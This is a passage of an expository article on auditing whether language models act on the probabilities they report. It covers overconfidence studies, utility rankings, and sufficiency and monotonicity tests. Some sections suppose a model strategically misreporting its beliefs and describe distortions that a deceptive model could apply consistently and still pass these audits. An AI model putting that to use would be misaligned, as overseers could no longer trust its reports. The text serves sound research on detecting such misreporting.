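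The researchers' decision prompt happens to ask every model what it would say if it had to choose, and the answer could expose this. When forced to choose, this model switches from "healthy" to "ill" at a real illness probability of 20%, which it reports as 43%. The costs that the auditor mistakenly inferred predict a switch at 55%. The discrepancy would show that an assumption was wrong, though not necessarily the assumption that the model reports honestly. A sincere model would give the same answers if it thought deferring was three times as costly for healthy patients, who would undergo needless tests, as for sick ones.

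The experiment also did not test strategic misreporting, since nothing in it gave the models a reason to misstate their beliefs. A model that cared little about missed illnesses but wanted to look cautious could understate the probability of illness. It would then seem to order tests at very low risks, and the audit would infer a high cost ratio.

### When overconfidence looks like a taste for risk

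An auditor can infer more from choices with dollar payoffs than from choices that risk medical errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. The model could decline any contract, and it estimated its chance of success before each decision. Half the tasks were ones every model had solved and half were ones every model had failed, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

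Suppose a model accepts contracts that pay a dollar if it completes them correctly and lose a dollar if it doesn't. It succeeds 40% of the time, so it loses an average of 20 cents per contract. An observer who assumes that the model knows its odds has to conclude that it is risk-seeking. If winning a dollar has a utility of 1 and declining has a utility of 0, accepting makes sense only if losing a dollar has a utility no worse than −0.67. But if the model reported an 80% chance of success, accepting would make sense even if losing a dollar had a utility of −4. The model may therefore be strongly risk-averse and overestimate its ability.

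Barkan and colleagues found this second pattern. For each amount of money that a model had accumulated, they looked for the success estimate above which it accepted contracts. A single threshold correctly sorted nearly all its decisions. At the threshold *t*, a rational agent with *w* dollars is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility function *u* must satisfy

*t* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *t*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

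If *u*(0) is 0 and *u*(1) is 1, a threshold of 75% at zero dollars gives *u*(−1) = −3, so the first dollar lost matters three times as much as the first dollar won. The researchers repeated this calculation at each level of wealth to trace a whole utility function for each model. Every model overestimated its chances and was risk-averse at every level of wealth.

Better estimates would address this fault. A developer who mistook the models for risk-seekers might instead train them to be more cautious, although they were cautious already, and they might then refuse work they could do well. Some models improved during the experiment, where they could see the results of earlier contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of what it was offered, the proportion that a perfect forecaster would accept, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and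 roughly broke even.

There are three reasons to be careful about concluding that the models are risk averse. First, they gave the estimate and the decision in one short reply, so a model may have chosen "yes" or "no" partly to suit the number it had just written. Yamin and colleagues prevent this by asking for the two in separate windows. Second, the instructions told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident of completing, and a model that obeyed would look averse to losses. Third, the reported probabilities may be biased. If a model always reports three times the odds it acts on, an apparent threshold of 75% is really a threshold of 50%, and the model isn't risk averse. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported confidence may differ from the confidence that guides decisions. They take some reassurance from how well the reports predict the choices, but reports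 with a constant bias would predict them just as well.

The overestimates are easier to confirm, since anyone can compare them with the results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked each model to review finished solutions to 100 software tasks that the same underlying model had written. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its solutions an average 73% chance of being correct, but 35% were correct. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

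Newer models can also be overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that survived an audit, it gave itself a 61.7% chance on average but settled nine, or 10.3%. Selecting problems by their estimates favours those with estimates that are too high, so the gap probably overstates the model's general overconfidence. The estimates were still informative, since a conjecture it settled had a higher estimate than one it didn't settle about 71% of the time.

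These experiments measure what models say about their chances, whereas *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured their choices by letting models from six families either answer a question themselves or delegate it. Every model kept more questions than it answered correctly. Either overconfidence or a preference for answering could explain this, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell which.

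An auditor can't correct for overconfidence by assuming that all models overestimate themselves to the same degree. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied models that could either act on a prediction, such as one about a loan application, or refer the case to a person. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it referred cases, and it was too high in 66% of the combinations of model and condition tested. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred confidence of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 on some decisions about toxic comments.

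They also show how such errors distort inferences about values. If a wrong action is four times as bad as a referral, a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. A model that follows this policy but overestimates its chances by 10 points will act whenever its real chance is above 65%. An observer who knows only the real accuracy would infer that the model considers a wrong action less than three times as bad as a referral. In their results, overconfidence did not always go with a readiness to act. Mixtral 8x7B overestimated its accuracy the most, yet it referred most cases even when the prompt told it that its information was highly reliable.

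### Ranking described outcomes instead

Another way to study a model's values is to ask directly which outcomes it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made them pick one. They treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

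Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then found the means and variances that best fitted the answers. A single ranking described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Some rankings were disturbing: GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Mazeika and colleagues describe this as mainly a study of stated preferences. The model compares outcomes rather than risky actions, so the auditor doesn't have to ask for a probability. But the model's answer still depends on what it thinks each option implies, because the prompt presents the options as observations about the world and asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. For example, the model might rank property rights for AI systems highly because it values them in themselves, or because it expects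 them to make people richer.

The study also included uncertain prospects. Some had stated odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. For others, such as a party winning an election, the model had to judge how likely each outcome was. In larger models, the utility of a prospect came closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. An expected-utility maximiser would rank prospects this way, but ranking prospects is a different task from making a diagnosis or accepting a contract.

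A coherent ranking may have little influence on how well a model does a task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings for seven models in the same way and correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then set the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work on request, since work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons.

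Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences expressed in paired choices shouldn't count as evidence of motives in other settings. That is a good reason to infer a medical model's values from its medical decisions, as Yamin and colleagues do. Asking the models for probabilities could also help fill a gap in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. The models may have doubted that the sponsor existed or that better writing would change who won. If so, they could have cared about the outcomes and still had no reason to try harder.

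## What can outputs alone prove about a reported belief?

An auditor who fits costs to a model's decisions assumes that the model believes the probabilities it reports. But the auditor can also look for patterns of reports and choices that a sensible agent could not produce if it believed its own reports, whatever its values. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (later retitled *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*), Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) identified these patterns and searched for them in four models. For each case, the auditor needs the probability the model reports, the action it takes in a separate context window, and the true outcome.

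### A nearly rational agent

Even a sincere and competent model won't answer identically every time, so the standard has to allow for some randomness. Yamin and colleagues use what economists call a perturbed utility maximizer. This agent gives each action *a* a probability *q*(*a*), and it sets those probabilities to make

Σ *q*(*a*) × EU(*a*) − *C*(*q*)

as large as possible. The sum runs over the available actions, and EU(*a*) is the expected utility of *a* at the agent's credence *p*.

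*C* is a penalty for being too decisive. Without it, the agent would always take the action with the highest expected utility. *C* is strictly convex, so a blend of two different choice patterns always has a smaller penalty than the average of their penalties. The agent therefore does best by spreading its choices when the expected utilities are close. If *C*(*q*) is the sum of *q* × log *q*, the agent follows the logit formula that Yamin and colleagues used to fit costs. The tests below work for any strictly convex penalty.

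Here too, the utility *u* can depend on the action and the patient's condition but not on the rest of the record, because otherwise no model could fail. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) proves a similar point about human decision makers such as judges. If every characteristic of a case can affect what they want, any choices they make will fit some set of values.

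The restriction excludes some reasonable values. A doctor may think that missing an illness is worse in a 30-year-old than in a 90-year-old. If her probabilities were also too high for one of those age groups, she could report them honestly and still fail the tests. An auditor who suspects this can run the tests separately within each age group.

### The sufficiency test

The model has only the patient's record, and in the formula above the record affects the choice only by changing the credence *p*. Among patients with the same *p*, a perturbed utility maximizer must therefore screen the ill and the healthy at the same rate. If its reports are its beliefs, the same must hold among patients with the same report.

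Suppose a model reports a 20% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and 20 of them are ill. If it screens 8 of the ill and 32 of the healthy, it screens 40% of both groups and passes the test. If it instead screens 16 of the ill and 24 of the healthy, 40% of the patients it screens are ill, compared with about 7% of those it doesn't. The model has distinguished between patients it gave the same number, so it must have used information that it left out of its report.

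A model can pass with inaccurate beliefs. If 50 of the hundred patients were ill, the reported 20% would be wrong, but an agent that believed it would still screen the ill and the healthy at the same rate. Aversion to risk cannot explain a failure either. Yamin and colleagues show that the result still holds for an agent that gives small probabilities too much weight or fears losses more than it values gains, as long as the record affects its choices only through its belief.

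### The monotonicity test

If the only options are to screen or not, the expected utility of screening minus that of not screening is *p* × *M* − (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *M* and *F* are again the utility lost from a miss and a false alarm. This difference rises linearly with *p*, so the agent should screen at least as often at a higher credence as at a lower one. Suppose a model screens 30% of the patients it puts at 10%, 60% of those it puts at 20%, and 40% of those it puts at 30%. No fixed values of *M* and *F* would lead an agent that believed those reports to act this way.

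With a third option, such as deferring, no single action has to become steadily more common. Let *d*(*a*) be *u*(*a*, ill) − *u*(*a*, healthy), which is how much better an action turns out if the patient is ill. The quantity that must not fall as *p* rises is the average of *d* over the agent's choices:

*m*(*p*) = Σ *q*(*a*) × *d*(*a*).

To see why, take a lower credence *p* and a higher one *p*′. At *p*, the agent does at least as well with its own choice pattern as it would with the pattern it uses at *p*′, and the reverse is true at *p*′. When we add these two inequalities, the penalties cancel and leave

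(*p*′ − *p*) × (*m*(*p*′) − *m*(*p*)) ≥ 0.

Since *p*′ is larger than *p*, *m* can't fall.

The auditor doesn't know *d*, so a computer searches for the values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, that maximise the smallest step in *m* between neighbouring groups of reports. That smallest step is the model's score. The invented model from earlier diagnosed illness, ruled it out and deferred for 26, 26 and 48 of a hundred patients at 20%, and for 42, 6 and 52 at 40%. The best choice of *d* is 1 for diagnosing illness and for deferring, and 0 for ruling illness out. Then *m* rises from 0.74 to 0.94, so the score is 0.20. A positive score is a clear pass, a score of zero is a weak pass, and a negative score means no fixed values fit.

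The search can also reverse the scale. A model that screened patients less often the more likely it thought they were to be ill would still pass, because it would count as an agent that wanted to screen healthy people.

### What a pass establishes

Any sincere perturbed utility maximizer meets both conditions. Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse, with a slightly looser penalty that is convex but not necessarily strictly convex. If a model meets both conditions exactly, then some agent of this kind believes every one of the reports and produces the same distribution of reports, actions and outcomes. (With more than two possible outcomes, a more general condition called cyclic monotonicity replaces the monotonicity test.)

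The proof constructs the agent by taking the reported probability as its belief. A theorem by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar then gives a penalty that makes the observed action frequencies the agent's best choice. Once the report is fixed, the outcome is independent of the action, so an agent that draws its actions at those frequencies reproduces the data.

A model that passes the test is "observationally equivalent" to a sincere agent. An auditor who has only these reports, actions and outcomes, and assumes nothing more about the model's values, can't devise another test to tell the two apart. The model may still be insincere, and it may not match the same agent on different patients. Yamin and colleagues say a pass is closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving that the model believes it.

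They illustrate the gap with an agent that acts at random and reports random numbers. It passes the sufficiency test because its actions have nothing to do with the outcome, and it passes the monotonicity test weakly because its choices never shift. It matches a sincere agent whose penalty is so steep that no belief could move it away from acting at random.

### How four models did

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on the four models from their study of costs, using the same four diagnoses, with 200 cases per diagnosis and five repetitions of each. For the sufficiency test, they estimated conditional mutual information, which measures how much an observer could learn about the outcome from the action after seeing the report. It should be zero if the report is sufficient. All 16 combinations of model and diagnosis failed, each with a 95% confidence interval above zero.

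A thousand answers per combination can reveal even a slight dependence, so the researchers also measured its size. They trained one statistical predictor of the outcome on the report alone and another on the report and the action, then compared their squared errors on new cases. In the invented example where the model screened 16 of the 20 ill patients, knowing the action would reduce the error by about 17%. The table gives each model's average reduction across the four diagnoses.

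| Model | Error reduction from adding the action | 95% interval | Monotonicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 0.063 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 0.074 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 0.112 |

The diagnosis affected how much adding the action reduced the error as much as the model did. The reduction averaged 16.3% for heart disease but only 2.1% for fever. For diabetes, the reduction was about 30% for Llama and less than 1% for each of the other models.

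Ordinary noise could produce a reduction in error of around 5%. Suppose a model reports 20% for a hundred patients, but when it decides in another window, it accurately puts half of them at 10% and half at 30%. If it screens only the 30% group, knowing the action reduces the error by about 6%, though the model has hidden nothing. The example is somewhat extreme, because all the patients are near the point where the model switches between screening and not screening. Still, when the researchers repeated a question, the models' reports had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Noise might therefore explain much of the failure by GPT-5 and DeepSeek. It can't easily explain Llama's failure on diabetes, where Llama's repeated reports varied by only 4 points.

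Smolin and Wilder later ran a less noisy version of the sufficiency test, which compared cases by a belief inferred from all 16 of a model's answers about each one. For highly capable models, the remaining dependence between decision and outcome was below 5%, on a scale where the invented example scores 40%. But the 16 answers include the decision being tested, so the result is better evidence that the models act on one consistent belief than that a single report captures that belief.

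On the monotonicity test, 9 of the 16 combinations had scores clearly above zero. Six had intervals that included zero but did not go below it. The last, Llama on fever, clearly failed, with a score of −0.011. Diabetes had the lowest average score, 0.010, which is unsurprising if the models gave most of those patients the same answer. Llama on infant colic had the highest score, 0.266, but also the worst conditional mutual information. Its choices followed its reports in a regular way but also depended on a good deal of information that the reports left out.

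The researchers also tried an alternative prompt, in which they told the model that they would score its probability by squared error, as in the quadratic rule that economists use with people. A model with a settled belief should give the same answer to both prompts, apart from noise. Two independent answers to the same prompt would typically differ by about 1.4 times their standard deviation. The differences between prompts were smaller than that for GPT-5 (0.11 at its minimal setting and 0.07 at its high setting) and for DeepSeek (0.09). Llama's answers differed by 0.22, whereas noise alone would give about 0.14.

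Llama's reports therefore depend on how the auditor asks. The other models' reports are steady, which suggests that noise and framing have little effect on them but doesn't rule out a bias that both prompts share. Mentioning a scoring rule doesn't guarantee honesty either, since the model gains nothing by scoring well.

Yamin and colleagues treat whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other as a separate question, because an agent can sincerely hold and act on inconsistent ones.

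### Distortions that pass both tests

Suppose a model always reports the square root of the credence it acts on, so it reports 4% as 20% and 9% as 30%. Suppose it also treats a missed illness as 24 times as bad as a false alarm. It is then equally likely to screen or not when the credence it acts on is 4%.

| Credence it acts on | Probability it reports | Share of patients it screens |
|---|---|---|
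| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 4% | 20% | 50% |
| 9% | 30% | 80% |
| 16% | 40% | 95% |

This model passes the sufficiency test. It reports 20% for exactly those patients to whom it assigns a credence of 4%, so it screens the ill and the healthy among them at the same rate. It also passes the monotonicity test, since the share of patients it screens rises with the report. But an auditor who finds that it screens half the patients at a reported 20% will conclude that it treats a miss as only four times as bad as a false alarm.

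When there are two possible outcomes, any strictly increasing distortion would pass the tests, as the square root does. It keeps the same patients together and in the same order, and the tests depend only on that grouping and order. Multiplying the odds by a constant, as in the earlier examples, is one such distortion. A strictly decreasing distortion would also pass, but the model's apparent preferences would be reversed. With three or more outcomes, order alone is not enough, and the general test would rule out some distortions. But an agent that always took its best action could still multiply the odds of each outcome by a fixed factor and pass.

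Yamin and colleagues tested whether poor calibration explained the sufficiency failures by correcting the reports with a rising curve fitted to the true outcomes. The estimated dependence increased in 15 of the 16 combinations. A strictly increasing curve couldn't have removed the dependence, for the same reason that a strictly increasing distortion can't create it. But the fitted curve has flat stretches, where different reports become the same number, and this probably explains why the dependence grew.

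The same difficulty arises because the tests allow for unusual attitudes to risk. An agent might sincerely believe an event has a 20% chance but treat it as 4% when deciding. It would have the same record as the square-root model, which believes 4% and reports 20%. An auditor would want to tell them apart, because the first agent needs help with its decisions and the second is giving false reports.

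An auditor could learn more by assuming a particular formula for the randomness in the model's choices. In the logit model that Yamin and colleagues used to fit costs, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' frequencies is linear in the probability, and a distorted report would usually bend that line. But Smolin and Wilder use a logit model that is linear in the logarithm of the odds, so a distortion that multiplies the odds by a constant only moves the line sideways. A bend could therefore mean that the reports are distorted or that the auditor chose the wrong formula, and a straight line does not prove that the reports are sincere.

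Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. Such an agent could follow quite a simple rule, but it would have to apply the rule consistently across conversations that share no memory. Selective lying is easier to detect. Suppose a model reports 10% for two groups of patients but acts on a credence of 30% for one of them, perhaps to hide how many expensive cases it expects. If that credence reflects a real difference in risk, the model will screen the sicker group more often at the same reported probability and so fail the sufficiency test.

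### What real outcomes could add

The sufficiency test already uses outcomes, but only to check whether the model's actions reflect something missing from its reports. An auditor could also compare the reports with how often patients turn out to be ill. If the square-root model's real credences were accurate, only 4% of the patients for whom it reported a 20% chance of illness would be ill. The auditor could then use 4% as the model's switching point and recover the correct cost ratio of 24.

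That calculation assumes the model acts on accurate beliefs. A model that sincerely overestimated the risk could leave the same record, and its real cost ratio would be 4. The outcomes show that the reports are wrong, but not whether the model knows better. Accuracy is also a strong assumption for models, which have often been overconfident about their own work.

Rambachan's study of New York City judges shows what an auditor can learn by making that assumption and testing it. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, based on the risk that they would fail to appear in court. Rambachan assumed that some characteristics, such as race, might affect what a judge wanted, while others, such as a history of missing court dates, affected only the judge's estimate of the risk. Nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have appeared, but because the courts assigned cases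 to judges almost at random, he could put upper and lower limits on the share who would have failed to appear.

A judge with accurate beliefs should not release one group of defendants while detaining a less risky group, if the two groups are alike in every characteristic that might affect the judge's values. Rambachan found that at least 20% of the judges studied did this between 2008 and 2013, and that their beliefs responded too weakly to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants.

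Auditing a model would be easier in some ways than auditing a human judge. The auditor has everything the model read, whereas a judge may learn something from a defendant's manner in court that the records leave out. In an audit based on old records, the auditor also knows the outcome for every patient, though a hospital using the model may never learn whether the patients it didn't screen were ill. But if the model failed the test, that would show only that the assumptions about its beliefs and values weren't all correct. If it passed, accurate beliefs could explain its choices, but different beliefs combined with different values might explain them just as well.

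An auditor can also try to fix the scale by telling the model the probability at which to switch actions. If the square-root model were told to screen anyone with at least a 20% chance of illness, and applied that threshold to the credence it normally acts on, it would start screening at a reported 45%, and the mismatch would expose the distortion. When Smolin and Wilder gave models thresholds like this, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three whose results they plotted, switched close to the stated threshold. That counts against a large distortion, but only if the model uses the same credence with and without the instruction. A model that writes down an estimate and compares it with the stated threshold will look consistent even if something else guides its decisions when it has no threshold.

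## Do reported beliefs predict what a model will do?

A model can pass the sufficiency and monotonicity tests and still be hard to predict, so an auditor also needs to know how well its reported beliefs predict the decisions that go with them. Studies that measured this found conflicting results, and the more pessimistic ones came first.

### Betting against a forecast

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models. They asked each model for its probability on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Then, in another prompt, they showed the model a market price for the same question and asked it to bet some of its $100.

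Whether to bet "yes" or "no" depends only on whether the model's probability *p* is above or below the market's probability *m*. How much to bet also depends on the goal. A bettor who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of their money should bet a fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of it on "yes" when *p* is higher. If the model thinks the chance is 55.4% and the market implies 45.4%, that is about $18 of every $100. A bettor who only wants the most money on average should bet all of it.

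A model might get the size of a bet wrong through bad arithmetic, so the side it bets on is the better test. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own forecast favoured, under either goal and every measure of belief. The GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Random slips can't explain a rate below half, and the models' choices of side were also similar under the two goals. The models may have been following some other rule, such as betting on the more likely outcome. A model that gives an event a 30% chance when the market's estimate is 20% should bet on "yes", but it would bet on "no" under that rule. The researchers checked that most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, but a fair coin has no likelier side, so that check would have missed this mistake.

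Seeing the market price might also have changed what the models believed, since a sensible forecaster often moves their estimate towards it. But moving part of the way would make the bet smaller without changing which side to bet on.

Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A model with usable confidence should be more likely to keep the answers it is more confident in. They scored this from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the rate of keeping answers rises steadily with confidence. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.84, but Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44.

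The score depended heavily on how confidence was measured. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when confidence was the probability it gave to the letter "T" after being asked whether its answer was true. It scored 0.64 when confidence was how often it repeated the answer over 100 attempts. The first score would suggest that the model abandons its most confident answers, and the second that it mostly keeps them.

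A measure's calibration was a poor guide to how well it matched the models' actions. Averaged over the tests, the probabilities that models stated in words had a lower calibration error than the letter probabilities (0.13 against 0.43), but they were also less consistent with the models' actions (0.36 against 0.47). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar problem when models could decline to answer. When wrong answers carried a high penalty, the models mostly kept answering, even though a simple rule based on their stated confidence would have avoided large losses.

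### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat any single answer as a noisy sign of what a model believes, so they asked about each case in 16 ways, each time in a fresh prompt with an instruction to reason first. In three of the prompts they asked how likely something was: as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges. In one they asked for a plain decision. In the other twelve they asked for a decision under stated conditions, which they described in three ways. For example, they might tell the model to screen a patient if the chance of kidney disease was at least a third, say that a missed case was twice as bad as a needless test, or offer a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. Anyone maximising expected value would change their decision at the same probability in all three.

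The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. One was kidney disease screening. In another, models read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, models read the materials of social science experiments and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average outcome.

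The researchers then assumed that a single latent belief *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. Numerical reports scatter around *z*. For each yes-or-no decision, the chance of "yes" follows

log[Pr(yes) / (1 − Pr(yes))] = *α* + *β* × log[*z* / (1 − *z*)],

where *α* and *β* belong to the prompt and *β* is positive. Together they set the switching point, and a larger *β* makes the switch sharper. With *α* = 2.2 and *β* = 1, a model switches at about 10% and screens about 69% of patients for whom *z* is 20%. With *α* = 6.6 and *β* = 3, it switches at the same point but screens about 92% of those patients.

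Smolin and Wilder estimated *α* and *β* for every prompt on one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable of their nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

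An auditor will often face a decision with no past examples to learn from. To simulate this, the researchers fitted the model to two of the three ways of describing a decision and predicted answers to the third, then did the same with domains. Predictions remained highly accurate for the best models even when both the description and the domain were new, but accuracy fell substantially for weaker models.

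Most audits ask for one probability rather than 16 answers. For the best models, that one number captured over 90% of the above-guessing predictive performance of all the other answers combined. For example, if the full set achieved a concordance of 0.90, a single report would achieve at least 0.86. In weaker models, the single report captured noticeably less, and the full set also predicted less well because the answers fitted together poorly.

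Some of this success may be easy to achieve because patients differ a lot in age and health. A model's report and its decision could both follow these obvious risk factors without sharing an estimate. The method also would not detect a constant bias in the reports, because it fits a separate switching point for each prompt and ties the scale of *z* to the reported numbers. High concordance shows that an auditor can use reports to tell which patients a model is more likely to screen, but the auditor needs more than that to work out the model's cost ratio.

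### Saying 60% and declining the bet

Smolin and Wilder ask how to interpret a model that gives an event a 60% chance but declines a bet on it at 2 to 1. The bet has a 60% chance of winning two points and a 40% chance of losing one, so it is worth 0.8 points on average. Pal and colleagues would count declining it as inconsistent, but several different models could give the same answer.

A model might accept such bets whenever it reports more than 70% and decline them whenever it reports less. Its reports would predict its bets perfectly, but it would switch at 70% instead of the 33% that the payoffs imply. Either the number it reports is higher than the number it bets on, or it isn't applying the payoffs as told.

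Another model might believe 60%, understand the payoffs and dislike risk. If two points are worth twice as much to it as one, it will decline the bet when losing a point is more than three times as bad as winning one is good. A third model might have no settled view. It might accept one bet at a reported 40% and decline others at 60% and 80%, so no threshold would fit its choices.

The auditor can tell these explanations apart by replacing the bet with an explicit instruction or with the costs of errors. A risk-averse model has no reason to ignore an instruction to screen everyone whose probability of illness is above 33%, because the instruction mentions no payoffs. When the prompt gives the costs of errors, a model that gives disproportionate weight to large losses should screen at lower probabilities, to avoid the greater cost of a missed illness. A model that requires too high a probability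 in all three versions is therefore unlikely to be acting from risk aversion alone. If it does so only for bets, it may be averse to risk or just to betting.

Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. Their choices still followed the latent belief, which suggests that the models had degrees of belief but did not reliably turn them into the probabilities the instructions called for. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

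In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models have a settled view. They gave models the same case with nine different pairs of error costs, so that the probability at which the right answer switches from "no" to "yes" ranged from 10% to 90%. A model with a stable belief should say "yes" at switching points up to some threshold and "no" above it. GPT-5.5 did so in every case when it could reason before answering, and in 82% to 90% of cases when it couldn't. Qwen 3.6, a smaller open model tested without reasoning, did so in only 45% to 71% of cases, depending on how complex they were. In many cases, no single belief could explain Qwen's decisions, even though it stated a probability whenever the researchers asked.

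### Bad estimates or bad decisions

A model can make a poor decision because its estimate is wrong or because it doesn't act on its estimate. Sun and colleagues measured these two failures separately. The models read a table of past examples with up to five features and estimated the chance that a new example would have a positive outcome. The researchers knew the true probability because they had generated the tables. They also stated the penalties for false positives and false negatives.

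Suppose the true chance of a positive case is 30%, a false alarm has a loss of 4, and a miss has a loss of 6. The expected loss is then 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 for answering "positive" and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for answering "negative". "Positive" is the better answer only when the chance is above 40%. If the model reports 50%, its report implies the answer "positive", which has an expected loss 1 higher than the best choice. Sun and colleagues call this difference the belief loss. If the model does answer "positive", all of its excess loss comes from the bad estimate. If it answers "negative", its expected loss is 1 lower than its report implied, so the second part of the excess loss, which they call the optimization residual, is −1. A negative residual suggests that the model may have decided using a better estimate than the one it reported.

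The table gives average losses on the hardest version, with five features, as a percentage of the largest possible loss.

| Model and reasoning setting | Total loss | Belief loss | Optimization residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 4.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
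| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, none | 9.3 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini made worse decisions with little or no reasoning than with more, even though the probabilities they reported were at least as good for choosing actions. Claude Sonnet did about equally well either way. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the reported probabilities would miss that reasoning improves the first two models' decisions.

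Sun and colleagues also varied where GPT-5.5 got its probability. When the model could reason, its decisions agreed with its reported probabilities 98.4% of the time if it reported and decided in separate conversations, 99.8% if it did both in the same conversation, and 100% if it saw its reported probability without the evidence. Since it could apply a probability it was given, the few mismatches probably arose because its estimates differed slightly between the two conversations. Without reasoning, agreement was between 87% and 90% in all three conditions. Giving the model its own number barely helped, which suggests that it had trouble turning a probability into a decision, although it may also have ignored the number.

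These figures are encouraging for reasoning models, but the prompts stated the penalties. A model may not compare its estimate with a threshold unless a prompt suggests one.

Training can also make a model's decisions agree less with its reports. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to report more accurate probabilities of severe hail. Its belief loss fell by 12.5 percentage points, but its total loss in separate conversations fell by only 2.4 points. The reports had improved more than the decisions, which agreed with them 16 points less often than before. When the researchers rewarded good decisions instead, the total loss fell by 18 points and the belief loss by only 2. Results differed on the other two tasks. On the tables of examples, for instance, training only the reports raised agreement by about 10 points. An auditor who has found that a model's reports predict its decisions should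 therefore check again after the developer retrains it.

### Does the belief belong to the model or to one conversation?

Even a model that reasons well may reason differently each time it considers the same case. In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, about half of the variation in the model's reports about a case came from which passage of reasoning it was continuing.

Suppose a model's reports about one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half of their variance comes from the passage. Two reports that follow the same passage will typically differ by 10 points, and two that follow different passages by about 14. Averaging many reports made after one passage removes the variation among them but keeps the variation due to the passage. An auditor who wants to explain the decision the model made after that passage should keep the variation due to the passage,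 because it reflects the belief the model had just reached through it.

Smolin and Wilder also replayed each passage before all 16 prompts. Reports predicted decisions better when both followed the same passage. The patient's record was identical either way, so this is evidence against the idea that reports and decisions merely follow the same risk factors. Because reports from other passages still had some predictive power, part of what a model believes about a case seems to come from its training, which all its conversations share, and part from the reasoning in a particular conversation. The researchers tried only two models, neither of them their strongest, so the split may be different in other models.

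*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that written reasoning strongly influences actions. Its agents moved around simple worlds described in text. When the researchers replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage from a different decision and made it act immediately, its action followed the substituted passage. Editing the agent's internal activations during the reasoning gave the researchers much less control over the action.

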